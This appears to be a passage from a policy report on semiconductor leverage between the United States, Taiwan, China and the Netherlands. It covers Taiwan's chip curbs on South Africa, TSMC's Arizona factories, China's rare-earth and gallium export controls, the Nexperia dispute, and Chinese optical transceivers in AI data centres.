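Taiwan has openly tried to use chips against another country at least once. South Africa, which has close relations with China, wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from Pretoria to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 kinds of product to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called it the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon in this way.

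Two days later the ministry suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for negotiations (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025)). Bloomberg had described the restrictions as already in place, but the ministry had only given advance notice of them (Taipei Times, 2025), so South Africa probably didn't lose any chip supplies.

The threat seems to have worked quickly, but it led only to talks. It was a poor test of TSMC's power because the list included diodes and memory, which many companies outside Taiwan make. South African buyers could have turned to them or bought through a third country. Taiwan risked few sales. African Business' *Taiwan U-turns on chip export controls to South Africa* (2025) mentions reports that the government feared a backlash. That fear is understandable, because Taiwan's larger customers might wonder whether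 they could be next.

That November, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said Taiwan was assessing chip controls, among other measures, for use against countries that harm its interests, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). A small country with few chip factories is a plausible target. Taiwan's controls on China mostly follow American ones, and using controls against the United States would risk losing its main protector's support.

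*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its export rules with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States. This should make it harder to smuggle AI servers through Taiwan. It will also leave Taiwan with less to bargain with, as happened to the Dutch in September 2024, because a government that has promised to enforce American rules can't easily demand further concessions for doing so.

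### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its best technology on the island. Its "N-2" principle is that a factory abroad should be at least two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. A generation shrinks the nominal size to about 0.7 of the last one:

2 nm × 0.7 = 1.4 nm

TSMC is due to start making 3 nm chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Wu Cheng-wen, the minister in charge of Taiwan's science council, told parliament on 8 December that Taiwan would start on 1.4 nm at the same time, which would put Arizona exactly two generations behind. If Taiwan's start slipped, the gap would be smaller when Arizona began production. Wu didn't say whether he meant mass production or only trials.

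The principle has no legal force. 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026) reports that Wu admitted it was unwritten and that Premier Cho Jung-tai called it a tacit understanding between government and industry. Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator, objected that a rule without a legal basis or penalties would not stop companies from leaving if Taiwan became unstable. Wu replied that his council has a representative on TSMC's board, that the two sides talk constantly, and that the parent factory for every advanced process would stay in Taiwan.

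The government does have some formal powers. TSMC needed the economics ministry's approval to transfer $20 billion to its Arizona subsidiary, and received it in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026)). Liu also referred to existing laws on national security and core technologies. The ministry could refuse the next transfer, but it would then have to explain the refusal to the American government and TSMC's biggest customers.

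TSMC has commercial reasons to develop new processes in Taiwan, where most of its engineers are, but also to move them abroad faster. Its chair, C.C. Wei, said in October 2025 that TSMC was preparing to bring 2 nm and later processes to Arizona sooner because of demand for AI chips (TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Faster Shift to N2 and More Advanced Nodes in Arizona* (2025)). The company's plans for the site now extend to A14, its 1.4 nm process, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026). Under N-2, A14 could go to Arizona only once Taiwan was making chips at about 0.7 nm, so an earlier move would mean the understanding had failed its first serious test.

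### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC bought land in Phoenix in 2020 and now plans to invest $265 billion in the United States. That should pay for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reported that Trump put the figure at $365 billion in a speech on 4 December, but that TSMC confirmed it was still $265 billion.

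Most of this does not exist yet. The table's information on the first four factories is from July 2026 and comes from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), except for the second factory's start date, which comes from *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The information on the fifth factory comes from *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (Associated Press, 2026).

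| Factory | Progress | Production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Running and profitable | 4 nm chips since late 2024 |
| Second | Equipment due in the last quarter of 2026 | 3 nm chips from the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 | Probably 2028, if it takes as long as the second |
| Fourth | Site preparation | No date |
| Fifth | Construction began in December 2026 | No date |

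Yields at TSMC's first Arizona factory are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. This is evidence that TSMC can make advanced chips outside Taiwan, which many people had doubted. Reaching these yields took more than four years from the land purchase, and TSMC relied on its own staff and suppliers and on a 4 nm process that already worked in Taiwan.

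Trump has made much larger claims. He said in July that 40% to 60% of chipmaking would be in the United States by the end of his term (TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026)), and in October that America would soon have half of the world's capacity. His term ends in January 2029, when TSMC will probably have three working factories in Arizona. The company plans 13 new advanced factories in Taiwan over the next few years, 張 reports. Even if it builds all ten of its planned American chip factories, and all 23 are the same size, Arizona will have only 43% of TSMC's new capacity. Taiwan's existing factories would push the American share of the total well below that. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, doesn't expect the United States to match TSMC's capacity there (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)).

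The United States got much of this investment by applying pressure. Trump accuses Taiwan of stealing the American chip business and has threatened tariffs to make companies build in America. Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States. The Commerce Department describes a second $250 billion as additional Taiwanese investment, but Liu called it a ceiling on government loan guarantees, which would cost Taiwan much less unless the borrowers defaulted.

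TSMC is building factories in the United States partly because its American customers want them nearby, and not only because of pressure. Wei said these customers had urged TSMC to speed up the second factory, which he brought forward from 2028. The Biden administration had also awarded TSMC $6.6 billion. But Taiwan, which holds what is probably the most valuable manufacturing position in the world, still promised to move part of its production. It relies on the United States for its defence, so Washington could escalate in a way that Taiwan couldn't match.

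### What Arizona does to the shield

People who worry about TSMC's Arizona factories make opposite predictions. Pham and Scholten fear that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan if it can make its own chips. They support a few TSMC factories in Arizona as insurance, but not an attempt to copy the whole supply chain. Goldstein fears that TSMC's investment will give Americans a bigger stake in Taiwan's survival.

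Which is right depends on how long the Arizona factories could run without Taiwan. Their good yields suggest they could keep making their current chips as long as ASML and other suppliers kept serving them. They would have more trouble introducing the next process, since TSMC does its core research in Taiwan and perfects each process there first. AI chips also need advanced packaging and South Korean memory. If the United States lost Taiwan in the next few years, it would also lose most of its AI chip supply, so its interest in defending the island should stay strong. In the 2030s it might lose mainly growth in supply and new generations of chips, which would still hurt but be easier to live with.

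If China's leaders reason the same way, the Arizona factories give them a reason to wait, because the United States might respond with less determination to an attack in 2035 than to one in 2027. Taiwan has a reason to keep the newest process at home for as long as it can. Its cabinet promised in July to work towards this, hours after TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The N-2 principle can keep America dependent on Taiwan for new chips, but it won't stop America from becoming less dependent on Taiwan for ordinary ones.

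### China's authority over Quectel and Bitmain

The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies than the Dutch or Taiwanese governments have over theirs. China's export control law lets it require licences to export goods and technology, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work. Beijing can also steer private companies informally. When officials told Chinese internet companies to limit their use of Nvidia's chips, they largely complied, although they badly wanted the chips. Quectel would have little chance of resisting an order to stop exports to a particular country.

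| Company | Home government's power | Foreign hold on the company | What buyers face after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Export licences | American light sources, patents and export rules | No other source of EUV machines, probably for over a decade |
| TSMC | Approval of investment abroad, export licences and a board representative | American tools and software, and ASML's machines | Years of shortage, with some relief from Arizona |
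| Quectel | Export and intelligence laws, and informal pressure | Qualcomm's chips in most of its Western products | Perhaps 12 to 18 months of redesign |
| Bitmain | The same laws and pressure | TSMC's factories | Old machines that keep running but slowly lose ground |

So China can be more confident than the Netherlands that its companies would carry out an embargo, but the embargo would do less damage. The United States could also stop Qualcomm from supplying Quectel, or TSMC from supplying Bitmain, just as it could stop Cymer from supplying ASML. China could withstand the resulting confrontation better than the Netherlands could, because it doesn't depend on the United States for its defence and has other ways to retaliate.

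Direct authority over a company matters more for remote access, where a government needs the company's active and secret help. A Dutch official who asked ASML to sabotage a customer's machines would probably face legal challenges, leaks and questions in parliament. Quectel's engineers would have much less protection if they refused a similar request from Beijing. Foreign buyers therefore have more reason to suspect Quectel than a Dutch company, even without evidence that Beijing has ever given such an order.

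China's authority is weaker over production abroad. Beijing would have less leverage over Eagle Electronics in Ohio, which already has Quectel's designs, than over an American factory that needed regular deliveries of Bitmain's chips. The Dutch government also faced the limits of its authority abroad in 2025, when it took control of Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands with a large factory in China.

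## Chinese retaliation and the inputs it controls

China has more leverage from a few refined metals than from cellular modules or bitcoin miners. In late 2025 the United States suspended a new export rule in return for a pause in Chinese rare-earth controls, and officials on both sides described the two moves as an exchange. The main American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in place. Buyers are developing other sources of the metals, but the larger projects will take about three years or more.

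### What the chip industry does with these metals

An AI processor is mostly silicon, but the equipment that makes it and the devices around it need other materials. Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride are semiconductors that handle radio signals and high voltages better than silicon. Gallium arsenide amplifies the signal in phones and many cellular modules, and gallium nitride is used in radars and compact power supplies. Manufacturers add germanium to the glass core of optical fibre, make lenses for infrared cameras from it, and mix it with silicon to make some transistors faster.

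Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Magnets made with neodymium drive the motors that position wafers in lithography machines, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets strong when they get hot. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide because the plasma would erode bare metal and drop particles on the wafer.

Toolmakers need only small quantities, so they can stockpile cheaply. ASML's finance chief said in October 2025 that the company was well prepared for Chinese restrictions in the short term.

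### Why refining is the concentrated step

Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of it. When a refinery treats the ore with caustic soda, the gallium dissolves along with the aluminium, and the refinery can extract it with extra equipment. Australia and Guinea mine huge amounts of bauxite, but China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium because its refineries installed that equipment on a large scale. Plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production in the 2010s, when Chinese gallium was cheap. Germanium comes mostly from zinc refining and coal ash, and China's share is lower, at around 60%.

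Rare earths do come from mines, including large ones in California and Australia. China mines most of the world's supply too, but its share of refining is higher, at over 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The elements are so alike chemically that separating them takes many steps. A refinery mixes the dissolved metals with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, then repeats this in tank after tank. Suppose each tank improves the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, reaching 99.9% purity, or about 1,000 to 1, takes 17 tanks:

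1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985

A real refinery has to do this for more than a dozen elements and recover what each tank leaves behind, so it may need hundreds of tanks. It also produces a lot of polluted water. A country that opens a mine without a refinery may still have to send its ore to China.

### Gallium and germanium from 2023

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August, citing national security. The announcement came days after the Dutch published their rules on ASML's machines. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, called it "just a start" and warned of more countermeasures if restrictions on Chinese technology continued. But the government did not publicly name a concession that would end the licensing.

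Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, because companies were waiting for licences. Shipments then resumed at a lower level. The United States made no concessions in response, and in October it tightened its rules on AI chips.

China went further on 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would "in principle" no longer allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and it promised stricter checks on graphite. It also threatened to punish companies in other countries that passed the materials on to Americans.

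Germanium cost just over $1,000 a kilogram in Europe at the start of 2023 and almost $5,000 by September 2025. The price of gallium also more than doubled. These increases are steep for the firms that buy the metals, but the sums are small relative to the whole economy. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. But Americans spend only a few million dollars a year on imported gallium metal, so China could cause hundreds of dollars of damage for each dollar of sales it gave up. Withholding bitcoin miners would cause far less damage per dollar of lost sales.

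### Rare earths in 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and the magnets that contain them. This was retaliation for the 34% tariff on Chinese goods that President Trump had announced two days earlier, not for chip controls. The rule covered exports to every country, so it also hurt European and Japanese companies that had no say over American tariffs.

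The effects came much faster than those of the gallium rules. Within a month, the price of dysprosium in Europe tripled to $850 a kilogram, and terbium rose from $965 to $3,000. In May China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and several European parts makers stopped production lines.

The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, but American officials soon accused China of holding up licences. The Commerce Department then told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to stop supplying chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China approved more licences, and the United States let the software companies resume sales in early July. China's magnet exports reached 6,146 tonnes in August, more than in the same month a year earlier.

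The next clash began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department issued its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China said that this and other measures broke the spirit of recent talks. On 9 October it announced controls on five more rare earths, along with battery materials and refining technology.

For the first time, China also claimed authority over goods made abroad. A magnet made in Japan would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold for sales to China is 25%. Chinese officials would individually review exports meant for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or the most advanced memory. This gave China a legal means of interfering with TSMC, Samsung and their suppliers, much as American rules interfere with SMIC's suppliers.

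Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, both sides retreated. China's commerce ministry and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent both said that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year and that China would do the same with its October controls. The United States also halved a 20% tariff it had linked to fentanyl. In November, China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States.

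### When the pause was due to end

The October controls never took full effect. China was due to bring them back on 10 November 2026, but its commerce ministry extended the pause the day before, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the ministry gave no details and that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. The extension covers all six notices from October 2025, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). China also extended the gallium and germanium suspension on 24 November, until 27 January.

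Global Rift reads the short extension as a reminder that China can bring back the controls whenever it likes. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, calls the gallium decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension may be short because it follows the wider truce. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports that Washington and Beijing formalised an extension of the whole truce, and analysts told Voice of America that the mineral suspension roughly matches the truce's timing (Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). China added two months to each of the old deadlines, so the new ones are still 17 days apart.

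The pause left much of the system in place. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, and China still forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users. The licence applications are themselves useful to China because they show which foreign factories use each metal, how much they use and for what. This resembles what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

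### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents or less. It sells more than 100 billion chips a year, largely to the car industry. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its chips went to a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing.

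The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Dutch court papers show that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid similar treatment. The affiliates rule of 29 September would have applied to Nexperia automatically. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He denied acting under American pressure and said that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and removed Wingtech's control over its shares in Nexperia.

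China responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors to export finished chips. Carmakers had only a few weeks' supply. The European carmakers' association said other companies made similar chips, but that approving new suppliers for specific parts and increasing production would take several months. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later put the cost of the shortage at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion.

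The Dutch side also had leverage, because the packaging factory in Dongguan needed European wafers. In late October Nexperia stopped sending them, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid. The European factories in turn relied on Dongguan for packaging, so neither half of the company could make many chips without the other.

China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after Trump and Xi met. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill. The concession was limited, because the court's measures remained and Zhang did not get his job back. Honda had to stop factories in Japan and China again around the new year.

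The company is still split. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. On 1 September Wingtech disclosed that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan ($330 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, and has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). It accuses the defendants of setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

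On 11 November the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. They deny planning to break up the company, though Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech's shares have fallen more than 70% this year (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

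### A cheap part that stops a factory

Nexperia's chips are among the simplest made, and several other companies make close equivalents. A carmaker still can't substitute one immediately, because a part that fails in the heat or after ten years of vibration could disable the brakes. The chipmaker has to test the replacement under car-industry standards. Then the company that makes the brake controller has to retest the controller with the new chip, and the carmaker has to approve the change.

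Suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, five days a week, and sells them for $30,000 each. Each car contains $5 worth of Nexperia's chips. The factory has three weeks of stock and needs 21 weeks to approve a substitute, so it stands idle for 18 weeks, or 90 working days:

lost sales = 90 × 1,000 × $30,000 = $2.7 billion

cost of the missing chips = 90 × 1,000 × $5 = $450,000

An extra 18 weeks of stock would therefore have cost the carmaker less than half a million dollars, plus storage, so the shortage looks more like a failure to keep stock than proof of lasting Chinese power. In practice the calculation is harder, because carmakers buy most of these chips inside parts from other companies and may not know whose chips they are using.

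A meter can't be sold without its cellular module, however little the module costs, just as a car can't be sold without its brake controller. Switching module suppliers would probably take longer than switching diode suppliers, because another company's diode can often fit the same spot on the circuit board, but another company's module may need a new board.

The damage would usually be smaller, though. A power company can install its new meters a year late, while an idle car factory loses millions of dollars a day. China could therefore hurt a Western country most by withholding modules from manufacturers that build them into expensive products, such as cars. Chinese firms supply a smaller share of modules there, about 34%, but Nexperia was not close to a monopoly either, and its chips mattered because particular designs already used them.

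China's leverage over Nexperia depended on a packaging factory inside China, and China has similar leverage over Quectel. But Qualcomm could stop sending modem chips to Quectel, just as Nexperia could stop sending wafers to the factory.

### Chinese optics in AI data centres

American AI data centres also depend on Chinese hardware such as optical transceivers, the small devices at each end of a fibre that turn electrical signals into light and back. A large AI cluster needs huge numbers of them because its chips constantly exchange data across distances too long for copper wire.

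*FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that seven of the ten largest transceiver makers are Chinese. The largest, Zhongji Innolight, has about 27% of the market for data-centre transceivers, according to the Chinese financial news article *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* (华尔街见闻). Estimates of the Chinese share vary with the product and the method. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) gives two figures from the research firm Counterpoint, and *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives the lowest estimate.

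| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Martindale | World market | 56% |
| 권 | Revenue from data-communication transceivers, 2025 | about 60% |
| 권 | World shipments, 2025 | about two-thirds |
| 华尔街见闻 | Shipments of the fast 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit models | over 70% |

Two American companies, Coherent and Lumentum, can match the technology but not the volume. In April 2026 Google ordered 12 million units of a newer kind of optical module for its next AI systems. According to 华尔街见闻, Innolight and another Chinese company, Eoptolink, will supply all of them.

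In August Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. The ban was meant to keep Chinese companies from stealing data, planting malware or disrupting American data centres, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). Officials hoped to publish it in 2026 but could still change or drop it. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reports that the government might impose the ban by adding the devices to the Covered List.

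Disruption is a more plausible danger than data theft. A transceiver contains a small controller with its own firmware, so a malicious one could drop data or fail on command. Unlike a cellular module, it has no mobile connection, so stolen data would have to leave through the owner's network, where a security team might notice it.

A ban would probably hurt American companies first. Counterpoint's analyst Neil Shah warned that cloud companies would pay more and that their AI chips would spend more time idle. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, says Western suppliers might not have enough capacity in time. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 B300s and needs three transceivers for each, at $1,000 apiece. If a tenth of the transceivers arrive six months late and a tenth of the chips stand idle, the late transceivers are worth $30 million. At November's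 rental price of $7.19 an hour, the idle chips would have earned about $315 million over those six months.

Chinese companies had begun to prepare before the draft became public. 华尔街见闻 reports that Innolight has expanded in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and that leading suppliers' factories outside China can now meet American demand on their own. Those factories would protect the suppliers from a ban based on where a device is made, but perhaps not from one based on who makes it. A listing normally exempts models that the FCC has already approved, so a ban would hurt more each year as data centres moved to faster models.

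The FCC adopted its component rule on 22 July, two weeks before news of the draft ban, so the rule's publication in September doesn't show that anyone dropped the ban. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) and other press reports that month, which said Chinese transceivers had escaped the FCC's new rules, concern this component rule. By 13 October whole transceivers were still not on the Covered List, according to 中财网's *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026), and there has been no public sign of a ban since.

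中财网 also reports fears that the component rule covers the processors inside fast transceivers. The rule could cover them only if a company on the Covered List, such as Huawei, made them. Most come from the American companies Marvell and Broadcom, so Washington could stop Innolight's production by cutting off its chips, but this would also slow American data centres.

China hasn't withheld transceivers either. Indium phosphide, the crystal used to make many of their lasers, would be a better target. China has required export licences for it since February 2025, and a shortage would hurt Coherent and Lumentum as well as Innolight's foreign factories.

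### Did retaliation change chip policy?

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of an exchange, because officials from both governments described the terms. For other decisions, the evidence ranges from an official's remark to timing alone.

| Decision | Evidence that Chinese pressure caused it |
|---|---|
| The US suspended the affiliates rule, November 2025 | Both governments described an exchange |
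| The US allowed sales of chip-design software again, July 2025 | American officials linked it to rare-earth licences |
| The US allowed H20 sales again, July 2025 | Lutnick linked it to magnets, but Nvidia had also lobbied for it |
| The Netherlands suspended its order on Nexperia, November 2025 | The minister called it goodwill after talks with China |
| The US offered the H200, December 2025 | Timing only |
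| The US has not issued a transceiver ban | Timing only, and American cloud companies had their own objections |

The United States gave up less in the first two decisions than it appears. The affiliates rule was only a month old when Trump and Xi met. Washington had stopped the software sales partly to make China release rare earths, and it resumed them within weeks. China therefore used its metals mainly to undo new restrictions. It got no relief from the controls on EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory or Nvidia's best chips, and there is little sign that it demanded any in return for rare earths.

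The truce also hasn't stopped new chip rules. The licence rule for rented compute took effect on 19 November 2026, ten days after China extended its rare-earth pause. Perhaps American officials thought China would tolerate a rule about data centres in Malaysia more easily than one that hit thousands of companies in China. They may have held back stricter measures for fear of another rare-earth cut-off, but that is hard to show from the public record.

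### How quickly buyers found other sources

The fastest way to replace direct shipments from China was to import the same Chinese metal through other countries. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years and more than those countries would normally supply. Traders were evidently shipping Chinese antimony through them despite China's threat of punishment. Customs officers find such metals hard to trace once repackaged, just as American officials struggle to trace smuggled AI chips.

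Building a supply independent of China takes much longer. The Australian company Lynas produced its first dysprosium oxide in Malaysia in May 2025, a month after China's controls, but it had been preparing for years and the amounts were small. In July the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the Californian mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. MP's large new magnet factory is due to start up in 2028. Alcoa, with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments, planned to begin extracting gallium at an Australian refinery by the end of 2026 and eventually to supply about a tenth of world demand. Even on that schedule, extraction would begin more than three years after China's first restrictions.

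Japan has been trying the longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. China held back supplies during a dispute over islands in 2010, and Japan responded by financing Lynas, building up stocks and using less of the metals. Its dependence on China fell from about 90% to 60% over more than a decade. The remaining dependence is mostly due to cost. Chinese refineries sell cheaply, so a rival needs either a guaranteed price or customers willing to pay extra for a secure supply.

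The EU passed a law on critical raw materials in 2024 to deal with this kind of dependence, but Maremonti found that it was still at an early stage in May 2026. Maremonti also recommends that Europe and Taiwan coordinate their stockpiles. That could help a great deal with gallium, because the chip industry needs little of it, and a few years' supply would cover most of the time it takes to open a new plant. Future AI chips can't be stockpiled in this way because they haven't been made yet.

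### A spiral or a standoff

The events of 2025 look like a good example of the economic security dilemma. The United States presented the affiliates rule as a way to close a loophole. China saw it as a new attack and responded with controls that copied American methods. Those controls gave the United States and its allies another reason to finance mines and refineries. The Netherlands intervened in a company to keep production in Europe, and the company's two halves are now suing each other.

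Deterrence explains what happened next better than a spiral does, because a spiral should have kept going. China announced its widest controls on 9 October 2025, but three weeks later both governments had stepped back, and they then kept to the main terms for more than a year. Each side had learned that the other could stop factories within weeks, and neither wanted to go through it again.

The restraint covers only some kinds of pressure. In October 2026, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi, the FCC moved to ban Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. It gave American laboratories until December 2028 to expand, according to The Star's *US bans Chinese labs from testing electronics ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China has kept its April 2025 licence requirements. Both governments are also still trying to depend less on each other, and as they succeed,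 each will have less reason to fear the other's retaliation.

The strongest evidence that the dilemma does not explain everything is that China imposed its first rare-earth controls in response to Trump's 34% tariff, and a perceived threat from a Chinese chokepoint was not his reason for that tariff. Henry Farrell and his co-authors could reply that China would have had less reason to prepare such controls if the United States had not first used chips against Huawei, and Xi's 2020 speech supports that reply.

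China's actions on 10 January may help show which explanation is right. If it restores the October controls without a new American measure to respond to, Matthew Pottinger's view that it wants chokepoints for coercion will look stronger. But Congress could pass the defence bill and its chip restrictions before then, which would make China's motive harder to judge.
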